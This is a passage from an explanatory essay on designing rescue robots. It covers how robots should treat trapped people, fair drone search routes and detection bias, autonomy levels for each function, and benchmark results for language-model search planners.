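| Light | The light at the person's face stays below 50 lux until she answers. Any increase takes at least 3 seconds. | A meter records the light while observers note who shields their eyes. Fewer than 10% do. |
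| Approach distance | The robot stops 1.2 metres away and waits for a reply or for 10 seconds. It then moves no faster than 0.1 metres per second. | Heart rate, film and a questionnaire show who was startled. Fewer than 10% were. |
| Two-way sound | The operator understands at least 90% of words whispered from 1 metre. The delay is below 0.3 seconds each way. | Volunteers whisper word lists and then hold a five-minute conversation through the robot. |

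Some of these numbers will not work in real rubble. A void may be less than 1.2 metres across, in which case the robot should stop as soon as it can see the person. The distance also needs testing for each robot, because the rules people follow when they approach one another may not apply to a machine with tracks and a motor. Snake robots call for extra caution because many people fear snakes, and Chitikena and his co-authors found no research on how a snake robot's movements affect people's emotions.

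### What the requirements cost

The robot's ten-second wait and its slow approach, at 0.1 metres per second over the last metre, together add only about twenty seconds for each person it finds.

Added weight and size are harder to accommodate. A snake robot, for example, must fit through gaps to reach trapped people. When a Carnegie Mellon team took one to Mexico City after the 2017 earthquake, rescue workers assumed that it had a microphone and a speaker and could carry food and water, but it had only a camera. Chitikena and his co-authors note that the missing equipment might have made the robot less mobile.

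The effect on power depends on how long the robot stays. Suppose a small ground robot has a 90 watt-hour battery, and its computer, camera and radio draw 10 watts while it is parked. Ignoring the energy it used to get there, it can wait for nine hours, or just under seven if sound and a dim light draw another 3 watts. In a ten-hour rescue, the voice would stop before the woman was free. A power cable would solve this, but the Mexican deployment showed that a cable needs an extra person to handle it, and it could also entangle the victim.

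A voice conversation at 24 kilobits per second in each direction uses 48 kilobits per second, about 3% of what a 1,500-kilobit-per-second video stream uses. But if concrete weakens the radio link to 200 kilobits per second, the conversation uses about a quarter of the link's capacity. The team then has to decide whether voice or video has priority. If voice does, the operator will have to steer with a poorer picture.

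### How far the volunteers' reactions can be trusted

Participants in the 128-person experiment judged later robots by the first one they met. Each volunteer therefore has only one real first encounter, so a team comparing several designs needs new people for each.

The threshold determines how many volunteers a test needs. If a design startled 10% of people, the chance that none of *n* volunteers would be startled is 0.9 to the power of *n*, which falls below 5% at 29 volunteers. A team that wants to claim with 95% confidence that the robot startles fewer than one person in ten therefore needs to test 29 volunteers and startle none of them. If it allows one startled volunteer, it needs 46. Comparing four designs with no startled volunteers allowed takes 116 people.

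Tests should also include bystanders, because a neighbour digging nearby may encounter the same robot. *Analyzing Human Perceptions of a MEDEVAC Robot in a Simulated Evacuation Scenario* (2024) shows one way to do this, with participants playing either a casualty or a bystander during a medical evacuation by robot.

Volunteers know they are safe and can leave, and they have not just been injured or lost their home. If a design frightens them, the team should reject it, but a design that leaves them calm may still frighten an injured person. Five minutes in a mock void also cannot reproduce the irritation that Murphy described, so a few volunteers should stay for several hours. Van de Poel goes further, writing that there are currently no good methods for validating whether a design embodies the values its makers intended. The tests in the table are good evidence of whether a design meets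 the requirements, but only partial evidence about the woman's well-being.

### Starting from a legal duty

A team can also start in the middle of the hierarchy, with an existing legal norm. Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 obliges warring parties to take "all possible measures" after each engagement at sea to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. In *Naval robots and rescue*, Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017) ask what happens to this duty when the only vessel nearby has no crew. If its designers gave it no means of helping, there may be no possible measures to take, and the navy could leave sailors to drown without breaking the rule.

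The three researchers interpret the norm by looking at the values behind it. Anyone at sea may one day need rescue, and keeping up the practice is a small burden on each vessel. Families need to know what happened to the missing. Survivors and their relatives should not have to live without hope. An enemy in the water is no longer a threat and is a human being in need.

The researchers then specify three capabilities. An uncrewed vessel could recognise that people are probably in the water and report their position. It could launch life rafts and flotation devices. A very large vessel might eventually take survivors on board, though in 2017 the researchers thought this was still beyond the technology. They consider only reporting plausible for aerial drones. A designer could make the reporting capability testable by requiring, to use illustrative figures, that the vessel detect a life raft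 at 500 metres and transmit its position within two minutes.

Opponents can reply that mines, torpedoes and cruise missiles have never had to rescue anyone. They can also say that a robot is only a tool, that the duty to rescue falls on the people who use it, and that rescue equipment makes a vessel slower and more expensive. An underwater vehicle that sends a report may reveal its position.

Sparrow and colleagues answer that a torpedo destroys itself, whereas many robot vessels remain at the scene after an attack and can carry out complex tasks. Even if robots are tools, people still need tools that let them fulfil their duty. Danger to the crew sometimes excuses a ship from attempting a rescue, but this excuse is weaker when there is no crew.

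The argument is weakest on the law. The researchers concede that the history of mines and torpedoes offers little evidence that Article 18 governs the design of weapons, and their firmest conclusion is about a moral obligation for vessels above a certain size. But the problem they found also applies outside navies. When a duty requires only what is possible, the people who write the specification decide how much it requires. For example, a fire service that buys robots without speakers ensures that no operator can be blamed for failing to speak to a trapped person.

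### When the values conflict

Critics object that these methods list values without ranking them, a problem the agri-food robot team encountered. IEEE 7000 includes a step for setting priorities, but the organisation selects the stakeholders who carry it out, so the ranking depends on whom it selects.

Van de Poel thinks it undesirable for designers to rank values using a single moral theory, because people disagree about values and are uncertain about morality. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), an empirical study, concludes that different ethical theories encourage different perspectives on a technology, and recommends drawing on several. Using several theories may well uncover values that a workshop missed, but it lengthens the list of values without ranking them.

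Suppose a team tests two versions of a robot on a rubble course with 100 hidden dummies. The slim version reaches 60. The version with a speaker and microphone is thicker and reaches 57, but it can talk to everyone it reaches.

The team could set minimum thresholds. If the robot must reach at least 55 dummies and 90% of volunteers must understand it, the talking version passes and the slim one fails. But if the team raises the first threshold to 58, no version passes. Whoever chose 55 instead of 58 therefore still ranked conversation against rescue, without having to say how much one is worth compared with the other. Thresholds also don't help the team choose between two designs that both pass.

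The trade-off becomes explicit if each person reached counts as 1 and the comfort of being able to talk counts as *w*. The talking version is then better if 57 × (1 + *w*) > 60, which means *w* must be greater than 3/57, or one nineteenth. A team that chooses the talking version is therefore committed to the view that talking to nineteen people while they wait is worth more than reaching one more person.

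Many people will refuse to put a number on that, and they may be right. Cawthorne and Robbins-van Wynsberghe accept direct trade-offs only for values that can be measured against each other. The calculation also doesn't show that the 57 people who get a conversation are different from the three who remain unfound. Even so, it is a useful check on a decision the team has reached in some other way. If the team finds one nineteenth absurd, it should look at its thresholds again.

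The best outcome is a design that removes the conflict. The slim robot could go in first, and a second robot could bring the speaker only where someone has been found. But a second robot needs an operator and takes up time, and a short-staffed crew may not have either. Chitikena and his co-authors suggest modular snake robots with parts that crews can attach and remove, which might achieve the same with one machine. A new design may not exist yet, though, when the service has to buy. Sonar removed the healthcare drone's conflict because that drone needed the camera only for landing.

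Another of van de Poel's strategies is to specify one of the values differently, though a team that keeps rewriting a norm until the cheapest robot meets it has abandoned the value. The team could replace the conversation with a recorded message and a steady light, which need less equipment. The woman would still know that help was coming, but she could not answer, and the students in Groom and colleagues' experiment felt isolated even with a robot that responded to their choices.

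The team often doesn't need a ranking, because people can agree on a requirement for different reasons. Medics may want two-way sound so they can ask about injuries, while relatives may want it so that the trapped person isn't alone. Where people disagree about a requirement, value sensitive design uses the "value dam", which means designers should avoid a feature if some stakeholders strongly oppose it. Cawthorne and Robbins-van Wynsberghe mention strong disapproval by 10% of the population as a rule of thumb for halting a drone operation. This protects minorities, but it could also let them block a drone that most residents want. Negotiation may instead let powerful stakeholders get their way, and the trapped person can't take part.

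As critics rightly point out, the methods do not rank values, but a fixed ranking would serve rescuers badly. Reaching people quickly matters far more than talking to them when gas is leaking into a building, but a voice may keep someone going when digging will take ten hours. A sensible team would first look for a design that removes the conflict between values, then set thresholds for whatever nobody should have to give up, and calculate the trade-offs among the designs that meet them. It should also record who chose each number and why, so that the people who later approve or use the robot know whom to ask when a threshold turns out to be wrong.

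## Deciding who is searched for first

A drone can search only one place at a time, so people elsewhere have to wait. Whoever writes its route planner affects who waits longest, even if the code deals only with distance and battery life.

*GLIDE* (2025), a framework for rescue with aerial and ground vehicles, includes a planner of this kind. When there are several victims, the planner orders them to minimise total travel time. Suppose one person lies five minutes to the west and four people lie together six minutes to the east. Reaching everyone takes 16 minutes if the vehicle goes west first and 17 if it goes east first, so a planner with this rule starts in the west. This saves one minute of travel, but the four people in the east wait 16 minutes instead of six.

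### A drone that starts in the city centre

Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *Fair navigation planning*, simulated a single trip of limited length by their drone that recharges in the city centre. They set the simulation in Oxford, with the fire station in Rewley Road as the base. They took the number of residents in each small cell of the map, with their age, ethnicity and gender, from the 2011 census, and treated the residents along the route as found.

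A simple planner that searched the 400 cells around the fire station, about one square kilometre, found many people because the city centre is densely populated. More than half were aged 20 to 24, who make up about 15% of the city's population. Older residents live further from the centre and are more spread out. Brandão and colleagues call this indirect discrimination, meaning that a rule disadvantages a group without mentioning it.

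The simulation shows how the distribution of a population affects a drone's route. Because it has no collapsed buildings and its drone never overlooks anyone, it can't show how many victims a real drone would find.

### Formal definitions of a fair route

Brandão and colleagues translated several theories of justice into rules that a planner can optimise. A rule can apply to people or to places. For people, *p*(*a*) is the share of group *a* among everyone the drone finds:

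*p*(*a*) = people of group *a* along the route ÷ all people along the route

*P*(*a*) is the same group's share of the whole city. For places, *c*(*k*) is the number of the route's steps in region *k*.

| Definition | Rule for people | Rule for places |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | *p*(*a*) = *P*(*a*) for every group | None given |
| Rawlsian | Maximise the smallest *p*(*a*) | Maximise the smallest *c*(*k*) |
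| Sufficientarian | *p*(*a*) > φ for every group | *c*(*k*) > φ for chosen regions |
| Prioritarian | Maximise the sum of √*p*(*a*) | Maximise the sum of √*c*(*k*) |
| Affirmative action | Bring *p* as close as possible to a chosen distribution *Q* | Give region *k* a chosen fraction of the visits |

Under demographic parity, the drone is equally likely to find a person from any group. A requirement to reach residents over 70 at almost the same rate as everyone else is demographic parity with a margin. The Rawlsian rule follows the philosopher John Rawls, who accepted inequalities only insofar as they benefit the worst off. The sufficientarian rule uses a minimum, φ, that the user sets. The square root in the prioritarian rule gives an extra visit more weight in a region that has had few visits.

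A minimum level of search coverage protects an outlying district only if it applies to that district. *Maximizing Detection Probability in UAV Search Missions using Random-Key Optimizers* (2026) describes a planner that uses a map of where victims probably are to direct a fleet of drones. The planner can either maximize the probability of detecting victims within a travel limit or minimize travel while reaching a minimum coverage. If that minimum applies to the whole map, the drones may be able to reach it by searching only the centre.

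### What fairness cost in Oxford

Brandão and colleagues used demographic parity on age for their main experiment. Their program starts with random sets of waypoints and connects each set to the base to form a route. It then calculates how many people each route finds and how far their age distribution differs from the city's, and keeps varying the best routes. This produces a curve of routes where improving one score would worsen the other. A person then chooses a route from the curve.

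Among the routes on the curve, those that matched the city's ages more closely found fewer people. The paper plots this loss but doesn't give a percentage for it. The route that found the most people, about 33,000, found slightly more than the simple search around the fire station and was also much fairer, so only further gains in fairness reduced the number found. On the program's routes, between 17 and 22% of the people found were aged 20 to 24. No route matched the city's ages exactly, and the method can't guarantee that it found the best routes.

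The researchers measured the mismatch in ages with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. The formula in the paper's appendix is for a related measure with no upper limit, so anyone who wants to reuse the distance will need to get its formula from another source.

Some definitions backfired. When the researchers asked for equal shares of every age band, the closest route was still at a distance of at least 0.46 from the target, and for ethnic groups the distance was 0.7, because Oxford's population is too uneven. A 50-50 gender target led to fewer men and fewer women being found than a target matching the city's own ratio. Correcting for ethnicity alone left the route skewed by age and gender.

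Taken literally, the formulas for the Rawlsian and prioritarian rules for people have the same weakness. The groups' shares of the people found add up to 1, so the smallest share is largest when all the shares are equal. Suppose a city has 900 residents under 70 and 100 over 70. Route A finds 90 of the younger residents and 10 of the older ones, so everyone has a 10% chance of being found. Route B finds 10 of each. Route B scores better on the Rawlsian formula because its smallest share is 0.5 instead of 0.1, yet it finds the same number of older residents and 80 fewer younger ones. The paper's text, however, describes the rule as maximising the chance that the drone finds someone from the least likely group. To program that version, a team should divide the number found in each group by the number of that group who live in the city.

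A shortcut in the calculation can also cause unfairness. Standard route planners such as A* need a score they can add up cell by cell, but the fairness of a route depends on everyone the drone has found so far. The researchers tried scoring each cell by how much its residents differ from the city average and adding up the scores, but the resulting routes were about twice as unfair by the original measure. This shortcut can steer the drone away from a neighbourhood where a minority lives, because its residents differ from the average.

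### The population data

All the rules for people require a map of who lives where. If the map leaks, it exposes the groups it was meant to protect. An observer might also work out where a group lives by watching the drone's route, particularly if the service has published its fairness rule. The data can also mislead, because a census records home addresses, and if an earthquake strikes on a school morning, most children are somewhere else.

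Many disaster areas have no detailed census. In *Fair navigation planning*, a short workshop version of the same research, Brandão (2020) suggests dividing the search fairly among places instead of groups of people. This avoids collecting data on age or ethnicity, but it is cruder, because equal visits to a street of tower blocks and a street of bungalows give each tower-block resident much less attention.

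### Two districts and one drone

Deciding who to search for first involves more than fairness between groups, because being found helps some people more than others. Suppose a drone has enough battery for one flight. A flight over the centre would find six young people and raise each one's chance of survival from 0.90 to 0.95. A flight over the outskirts would find two older people and raise each one's chance from 0.40 to 0.70. The average number of lives a flight saves is the number of people found multiplied by the rise in each person's chance of survival.

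| Flight | People found | Rise in chance of survival | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 6 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Outskirts | 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Outskirts, if people are harder to find | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

If the outskirts flight finds two people, a planner that maximises lives saved will choose the outskirts, where the flight saves twice as many lives as one over the centre. A planner that maximises the number of people found will choose the centre, and a service that reports only "people located" would prefer that route.

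If a flight over the outskirts finds only 0.8 people on average, a flight over the centre both finds more people and saves more lives. Ten flights over the centre would save 3.0 lives on average, while giving the districts equal attention, with five flights each, would save 2.7. This assumes that every flight over the centre finds six more people. If the second one found only three, it would save 0.15 lives, and the outskirts would be the better choice for that flight. The planner should therefore recalculate after each flight.

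The choice of where to search first depends as much on the survival estimates as on the rule. In the version with two older people, the outskirts flight would no longer be the better choice if it raised their chances of survival by less than 0.15, rather than by the 0.30 assumed. A commander will rarely know such figures precisely.

### Lives, priority and equal chances

The best argument for sending the drone wherever it will save the most lives is that everyone in the city could agree to that before the earthquake. A resident who doesn't know where she will be when it strikes has the best chance of surviving under this rule. But many people know roughly where they will be, and someone who lives at the edge of the city can predict that the drone will usually go elsewhere.

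Supporters also have to say whether they are counting lives or years of life. If the young people have 60 years ahead of them and the older people have ten, the centre flight saves 18 years of life on average and the outskirts flight saves only six, even though it saves twice as many lives. Counting years takes into account how much each person stands to lose. But it also implies that older residents' lives matter less, and a fire service could hardly adopt it without public agreement.

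Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The young people will probably survive anyway, so on this view their claim on the drone is weaker. The planner can express this by taking the square root of each person's chance of survival. In the version where the outskirts flight finds 0.8 people, the centre flight scores 6 × (√0.95 − √0.90) = 0.156 and the outskirts flight 0.8 × (√0.70 − √0.40) = 0.163. The drone now goes to the outskirts, although it saves fewer lives there on average.

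The theory does not require a square root, and a milder function would send the drone back to the centre. A strict Rawlsian rule avoids choosing a function, but it would favour the outskirts even if a flight there had almost no chance of finding anyone. It is also unclear who counts as worst off. A poor young man in a badly built flat may have had a worse life than a wealthy pensioner with a lower chance of survival.

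The argument for equal chances is that each trapped person has as much to lose as any other. If the drone always goes where the numbers are larger, the person in the outskirts never has a chance, and he can reasonably ask why other people's numbers should count against him. Tossing a coin between the districts would give him a chance. When the outskirts flight finds 0.8 people, the coin toss saves 0.27 lives on average instead of 0.30, a small loss. When it finds two people, the coin toss saves 0.15 fewer lives per flight, which is much harder to defend.

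Flying to each area equally often also doesn't guarantee everyone an equal chance of being found. Suppose 60 people are trapped in the centre and four in the outskirts. If a flight to the centre finds 10% of the people there and a flight to the outskirts finds 20% (0.8 people on average), the drone would have to fly to the centre two times out of three to give everyone the same chance.

Another view is that inequality is unfair only when it results from bad luck. Under this view, people who ignored an evacuation order might get lower priority. But a drone can't distinguish people who refused to leave from people who had no car, so this is a poor basis for planning its search route.

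Emergency triage combines parts of these positions. It gives priority to the worst off among those whom treatment can still help, largely to save more lives. In a mass-casualty incident, crews commonly sort patients into those who need immediate treatment, those who can wait, those with minor injuries, and those who are dead or expected to die. Someone expected to die may be worse off than anyone else still alive, but he waits because the same effort can save others. Brandão and colleagues are therefore only partly right when they describe treating those most at risk first as an accepted principle of disaster ethics and relate it to the prioritarian view. Equal treatment mostly means that crews must not favour the rich or well connected, and they don't normally draw lots.

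Triage supports the outskirts flight when the flight finds two older people. It doesn't settle the case with 0.8 people, where the more urgent patients are also fewer. Triage also relies on someone having examined the patients, but a search team has to decide before it knows who is there.

### People the software misses

Even a fair route helps only the people the camera and software detect. Searchers call the chance of finding a person who is in the searched area the probability of detection. Suppose four older people are in the outskirts. With a probability of detection of 0.5, the flight finds two of them on average, but with 0.2 it finds 0.8. This is the difference between the two outskirts flights in the table. Poor detection of one group can therefore lead a planner that maximises lives saved to search elsewhere, which further reduces that group's chance of being found.

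Clothing, posture and cover seem to make a large difference to whether a drone detects someone. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested two detectors on drone footage of a person who stayed still in the open, by a tree or half under the canopy. From 60 metres up, a person in earth-toned clothes was among a detector's 16 strongest candidates in 0 to 7.5% of samples. With a bright vest, the better detector reached 95% at 60 metres and 100% at 90 metres, but neither exceeded 33% at 117 metres. The samples were small, and height, pose and cover changed along with the clothing, so the vest may not explain the whole difference. The researchers' company funded the work, although they report that a standard detector beat their own. Someone with dementia who walks out of the house in a brown cardigan may therefore be harder to detect than a hiker in a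 bright jacket.

Darkness and dust are worse for detection software. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) report in *AegisBench* that software found 2 of the 759 people in 300 real drone images taken at night. In their simulations, one detector found 39% of people in heavy smoke, but 6% in dust that reduced the contrast about as much. The paper is a preprint from two authors at a high school, who have released their code and results for others to check. If the dust result holds up, it matters for earthquakes, because people near a fresh collapse are often under a cloud of dust.

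Thermal cameras can help find people. On a set of infrared drone images, the standard detector in Venkat and Anjali's study found 54.5% of people in recordings it had not trained on. They also cite an earlier thermal system that found a larger share, 38 of 42 people hidden in a forest, but searched a much smaller area to do so. Its drone flew at a height of about 35 metres and a speed of one metre per second, and eight flights covered roughly six hectares.

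The most detailed comparison of partly hidden bodies comes from street-level cameras. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians. Hiding the lower body made the detectors miss more people than hiding the head or upper body. The detector with the fewest misses overall (8% of pedestrians, compared with 44% for another detector at the same confidence setting) also had the smallest gaps between groups, so a buyer may be able to improve accuracy and fairness together.

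Human searchers don't remove the problem. In *Psych-Occlusion*, Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer (2024) asked online workers to find the person in aerial photographs taken from 10 to 90 metres away. Accuracy fell as the distance grew and less of the body showed, even though the workers knew every picture contained someone.

The evidence on age and skin tone also comes from images taken on the ground. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on images from vehicles. The share of children they missed was on average 20.14% higher than the share of adults. The gap was 1.19% between men and women and 0.44% between dark and light skin. Other research is less reassuring about skin tone. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite a study in which precision was 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in low light, and *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), which presents a dataset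 for testing face detection, reports that dark-skinned people tend to be at a disadvantage in that task.

No comparable measurements by age or skin tone appear to exist for aerial or thermal images. Children are likely to be harder to find from the air too, since a child half as tall as an adult covers only about a quarter as many pixels. Skin tone may matter less, because clothing covers most of the few pixels a person takes up from a height, and thermal cameras record heat instead of colour. A buyer should still ask for measurements, because these are only expectations.

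The training data make it difficult to search for children first. Russell Bernal, Scheirer and Cleland-Huang (2023) filmed 100 actors from the air for *NOMAD*, a rescue dataset, under a research protocol that admitted only adults. The rule protects children from taking part in a study, but it also means that a detector using this dataset is trained without any images of children. *SynPlay* (2024) instead uses computer-generated people, with four skin colours in equal numbers and one child for every two middle-aged characters. But its characters are between 140 and 190 centimetres tall, so the shortest are about the height of a ten-year-old.

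Missing a person also distorts the rest of the search, because an image with an undetected person looks the same as an empty one. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 50% chance that someone is in a sector, and a flight finds nobody. With a probability of detection of 0.8, the chance that someone is there falls to 17%. If the person is wearing earth tones and the true probability of detection is 0.05, it should fall only to 49%. A planner that uses 0.8 for everyone would wrongly send the drone elsewhere. The service should therefore use separate detection rates for different conditions and kinds of people. Where the rate is low, it can fly lower, use a thermal camera or send a crew on foot. It could also lower the software's alarm threshold, though this would cause more false alarms.

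### Who sets the weights

The fire service should choose the rule months before a disaster, together with the public authority it answers to and residents of different districts. Otherwise, the robots will use the manufacturer's default. Brandão and colleagues recommend showing people simulated routes at this stage, because stakeholders find it hard to judge a technology that doesn't exist yet. A service could simulate its own city and show residents of the outskirts how long they would wait. The simulation may also reveal a solution that sacrifices less than any weighting would. For example, a second charging point at the edge of the city would reduce the conflict between finding many people and finding older ones.

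A reasonable default is to save the most lives while guaranteeing each district a minimum number of flights. In the example with 0.8 people, giving the outskirts two flights out of ten saves 2.88 lives on average instead of 3.0. Those two flights also check whether the estimate of 0.8 was right. When two routes score almost the same, the estimates are too rough to separate them, and the drone can go to the district that has waited longer. People who give more weight to priority or equal chances can argue for a higher minimum and see how many fewer lives it would save on average.

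During the response, the commander needs a few routes to compare, each with the expected number of people found, the average number of lives saved and the chance of finding someone in each district. Brandão and colleagues suggest showing the largest difference between two groups' chances, which a commander could read as "12% in the centre, 3% in the outskirts". A Jensen-Shannon distance would mean little to most commanders. The display should also give a range for any figure that is based on a guess.

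The commander should be able to change the weights within limits the service has set in advance, as far as the law on dispatch and triage software allows. She also needs to correct the facts behind the weights, for instance by adding a school missing from the census or replacing population figures with a damage map. The software then has to produce a new route quickly. The random-key planner has a limit of 120 seconds, but Brandão and colleagues say that methods for calculating a whole curve of trade-offs are still slow. A service could calculate the curve for typical disasters in advance and use the faster planner when a disaster happens.

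The system should record each change to the weights with the commander's name and reason, and the next commander should confirm or reset the weights when the shift changes. Otherwise the drone might still be searching the following afternoon with a weight chosen for the first night, when most people were asleep at home. If a commander sends every flight to the centre, the map should mark the outskirts as unsearched, so that nobody takes the lack of sightings there to mean there are no victims.

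## Choosing how much the robot does by itself

A commander needs time and a working radio link to change a planner's weights, check a sighting or redirect a robot. She may have neither when the robot is searching rubble, so the people who design and buy it have to decide in advance which functions it carries out without her.

Each function needs its own level of autonomy, because some errors do far more harm than others. If software steers a tracked robot into a dead end in a collapsed car park, the robot loses a minute reversing out, but if it pulls away a slab that was holding up the ceiling, the collapse can't be undone. It is reasonable to let the software steer here without an operator's approval, but not to let it choose which slab to pull.

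### Ten levels and four kinds of function

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles, published the best-known scale of autonomy in 1978. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in 2000, in roughly these steps:

1. The human does everything.
2. The software lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
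5. It carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the human.
8. It acts and informs the human only if she asks.
9. It acts and informs the human only if its own rules call for it.
10. It acts and ignores the human.

For rescue robots, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most, because the robot no longer needs the operator's approval and acts unless she objects before a countdown ends. An operator who has lost her radio link can't object, so a broken link has the same effect as her approval. A service that wants any function at level 6 should require the countdown to stop when the link drops.

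Parasuraman and his co-authors also argued that one system can have different levels of automation for different kinds of work: acquiring information, analysing it, making decisions and carrying out actions. In a search, mapping is acquisition and detecting people is analysis. Ranking people and declaring an area searched are decisions, while driving, moving rubble and delivering supplies are actions. They thought reliable software could often take over acquisition and analysis, but were more cautious about automating decisions where a mistake could have serious consequences.

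That is a sensible starting point, though the four kinds don't sort rescue functions by danger. Driving and moving rubble are both actions, but the car park example shows how much their dangers differ. Missing someone with a detector is an error of analysis, and it can lead to a death as surely as a bad decision can.

### Five questions for each function

A design team can choose a level by asking the same five questions of every function.

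1. Can anyone undo an error?
2. Will anyone notice it? *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) points out that robots cannot detect some of their own failures, such as misrecognised objects, and so cannot ask for help with them.
3. How long can the robot wait for an answer?
4. Will the radio link hold for that long?
5. Does the choice weigh one person against another?

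Level 7, where the robot acts and then reports, is a reasonable place to start. If a decision involves weighing people against each other, the team should go no higher than level 4. If nobody can undo an error and there is time to ask, the limit should be level 5. If nobody would notice an error, the robot should provide evidence a person can check, such as the images a result is based on. If an operator's answer would come too late, or the link is likely to fail, people have to set the limits beforehand.

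The table applies these rules to seven functions. The levels are proposals for a service to argue about with its crews.

| Function | Can anyone undo an error? | Will anyone notice? | Time to wait | Weighs people? | With a link | Without a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving or flying | Usually | Yes, from video or position | Seconds | No, once someone has set the destination | Level 7 | Continues within set limits |
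| Mapping | Yes, by mapping again | Sometimes, if two maps disagree | Minutes | No | Level 8 | Continues and stores the map |
| Detecting people | A false alarm, yes; a miss, often not | A false alarm, yes; a miss, no | Minutes | Indirectly, if it misses some groups more often | Level 7 for marking images, which people then check | Stores sightings and takes them back into radio range |
| Ranking people | Rarely, once a crew has started digging | Rarely | Minutes | Yes | Level 3 or 4 | Keeps the commander's last order |
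| Declaring an area searched | Only until crews leave or heavy machinery arrives | No | Minutes to hours | Yes, because the search moves to other people | Reports the remaining probability; the commander decides | Stores the figure |
| Moving rubble | No | Yes, but too late | Minutes to hours | Sometimes, if the load shifts onto someone else | Level 1 | Stops |
| Delivering supplies | Partly | Only if the person can answer | Minutes to hours | Yes, if supplies are short | Level 5 | Delivers only what a medic approved before launch |

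A function's row in the table can change with conditions. A heavy robot that drives across a slab with someone underneath is also moving rubble, so the commander should be able to mark ground where an operator must steer. *Robotics in Search and Rescue (SAR) Operations* goes further than the table and advises that a robot should not alter the site at all, for the safety of trapped people. That is too strict where a crew would otherwise move the same rubble by hand, but it is a good default for a robot working alone.

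### What one supervisor could do with a team of robots

There are practical reasons to give robots more autonomy: communication links fail in rubble, operators are scarce, and a robot that waits for instructions wastes time. One police department in the study by Zhou and colleagues has 69 sworn officers, so it would struggle to assign one to each robot.

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, built a contest around this problem. In the final of its Subterranean Challenge in September 2021, each team had an hour to find 40 objects hidden in an underground course in Kentucky, including mannequins representing survivors. Teams scored a point for each report that identified an object correctly and located it to within five metres. Once the robots had entered the course, only one person per team could communicate with them. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022),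 the winners' account, says this rule was meant to push teams to make their robots highly autonomous.

*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that Team MARBLE's robots scored 18 objects while their supervisor intervened by hand only five times. But seven of those objects came from first-person video, and radio conditions were better than the team had expected. With a worse link, the team might well have lost some of those seven.

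In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) measured what the supervisor adds. They ran twelve half-hour searches in Brisbane with the robots of the CSIRO team, which had tied for the top score in Kentucky. In half the runs, the operator could redirect or steer the robots at any time. In the other half, the robots chose where to go, and the operator only confirmed what they had detected. Each pair of runs used the same course and operator.

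The researchers report that the teams with an active operator found 90 of 96 objects and the self-directed robots found 81. Their run-by-run tables add up to 79 for the self-directed robots, apparently because the total includes two objects that came in after time ran out. The results were close in routine conditions, but one pair of runs accounts for seven objects of the difference. In those runs, a newly placed obstacle left a narrow gap. The self-directed robots got stuck there and found 7 objects, while the operator got his robots past it and found 14.

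Active operators were slower to deal with what the robots found. On average they took 1 minute 43 seconds to open a detection and another 1 minute 41 seconds to report it, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds and 31 seconds for operators who had nothing else to do. In one run a robot detected the survivor mannequin after 43 seconds, and the operator first looked at the image more than ten minutes later. The scoring gave no extra credit for survivors, and the operators always did the self-directed run second, when they already knew the course. The delay may therefore be smaller in a real rescue, but the operator would still have to divide their attention between steering and checking sightings.

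The study had only two operators, each with about 100 hours of experience. Link failure is the strongest reason for autonomy, but the study did not test it because the researchers placed the radio relays in advance. The results still support dividing the work so that the robots explore by themselves and a person sets priorities, helps at difficult spots and confirms sightings.

### Decisions to leave with people

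A planner with well-chosen weights can rank places to search without making moral judgements, because people made those judgements when they chose the weights. This works only in cases they anticipated. Suppose a crew has told a trapped man that it will be back within the hour, and the planner then ranks a cellar with two people in it above his location. A commander may decide to keep the promise, or may decide that two lives outweigh it. Because the planner has no weight for promises, the man is left waiting without anyone having considered whether the promise should change the order.

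Unfamiliar situations also cause trouble for simpler functions such as driving, as the narrow gap in Brisbane did. And if the man dies, his family can ask the commander why she sent the crew elsewhere. She can give her reasons, admit a mistake and face the consequences. A robot can do none of this, even if lawmakers or courts eventually decide who pays.

These reasons support leaving decisions to a human only when the human has the time and information to make them. People can also make things worse by stepping in. An operator in Robinson and colleagues' study recalled a cave run in which operators distrusted the software, took manual control and overturned the robots, damaging them.

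### Language models as planners

Researchers now use language models to turn an instruction such as "search the east side and send the rover to anyone you find" into steps for robots. The models can interpret clues that nobody programmed in advance, like a backpack beside a trail, but they have performed poorly at searching so far.

*ESARBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 simulated drone searches in mountains, desert, snow and coastal terrain, with clues placed as in real rescue cases. The best system combined a language model with a three-dimensional map and located 13.9% of the victims. A classical method that heads for unexplored ground located 8.2%. When the language model steered the drone directly, it located 3.5%, barely more than the 2.7% located by random movement. Zhang and colleagues note that the two strongest systems had no way of judging when a search for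 several targets was complete.

All the language-model systems in that test used the same model, Qwen3.5-Plus, so a stronger one might do better, but newer results from outside rescue suggest that the difficulty persists. In *RoboQuest* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol failed most of their search and inspection tasks, although they carried out the physical skills reliably when the researchers supplied the hidden information. The most common cause, in 43 to 46% of failures, was that the model had never observed the evidence it needed. In *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), which tested longer robot tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol completed about 74% of the tasks but resumed interrupted work only 57% of the time. Rescue robots would face similar interruptions from aftershocks or urgent sightings.

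The levels in the table fit this pattern. These models are better at carrying out a movement than at assessing whether they have searched thoroughly enough, so declaring an area searched is the worst function to give them.

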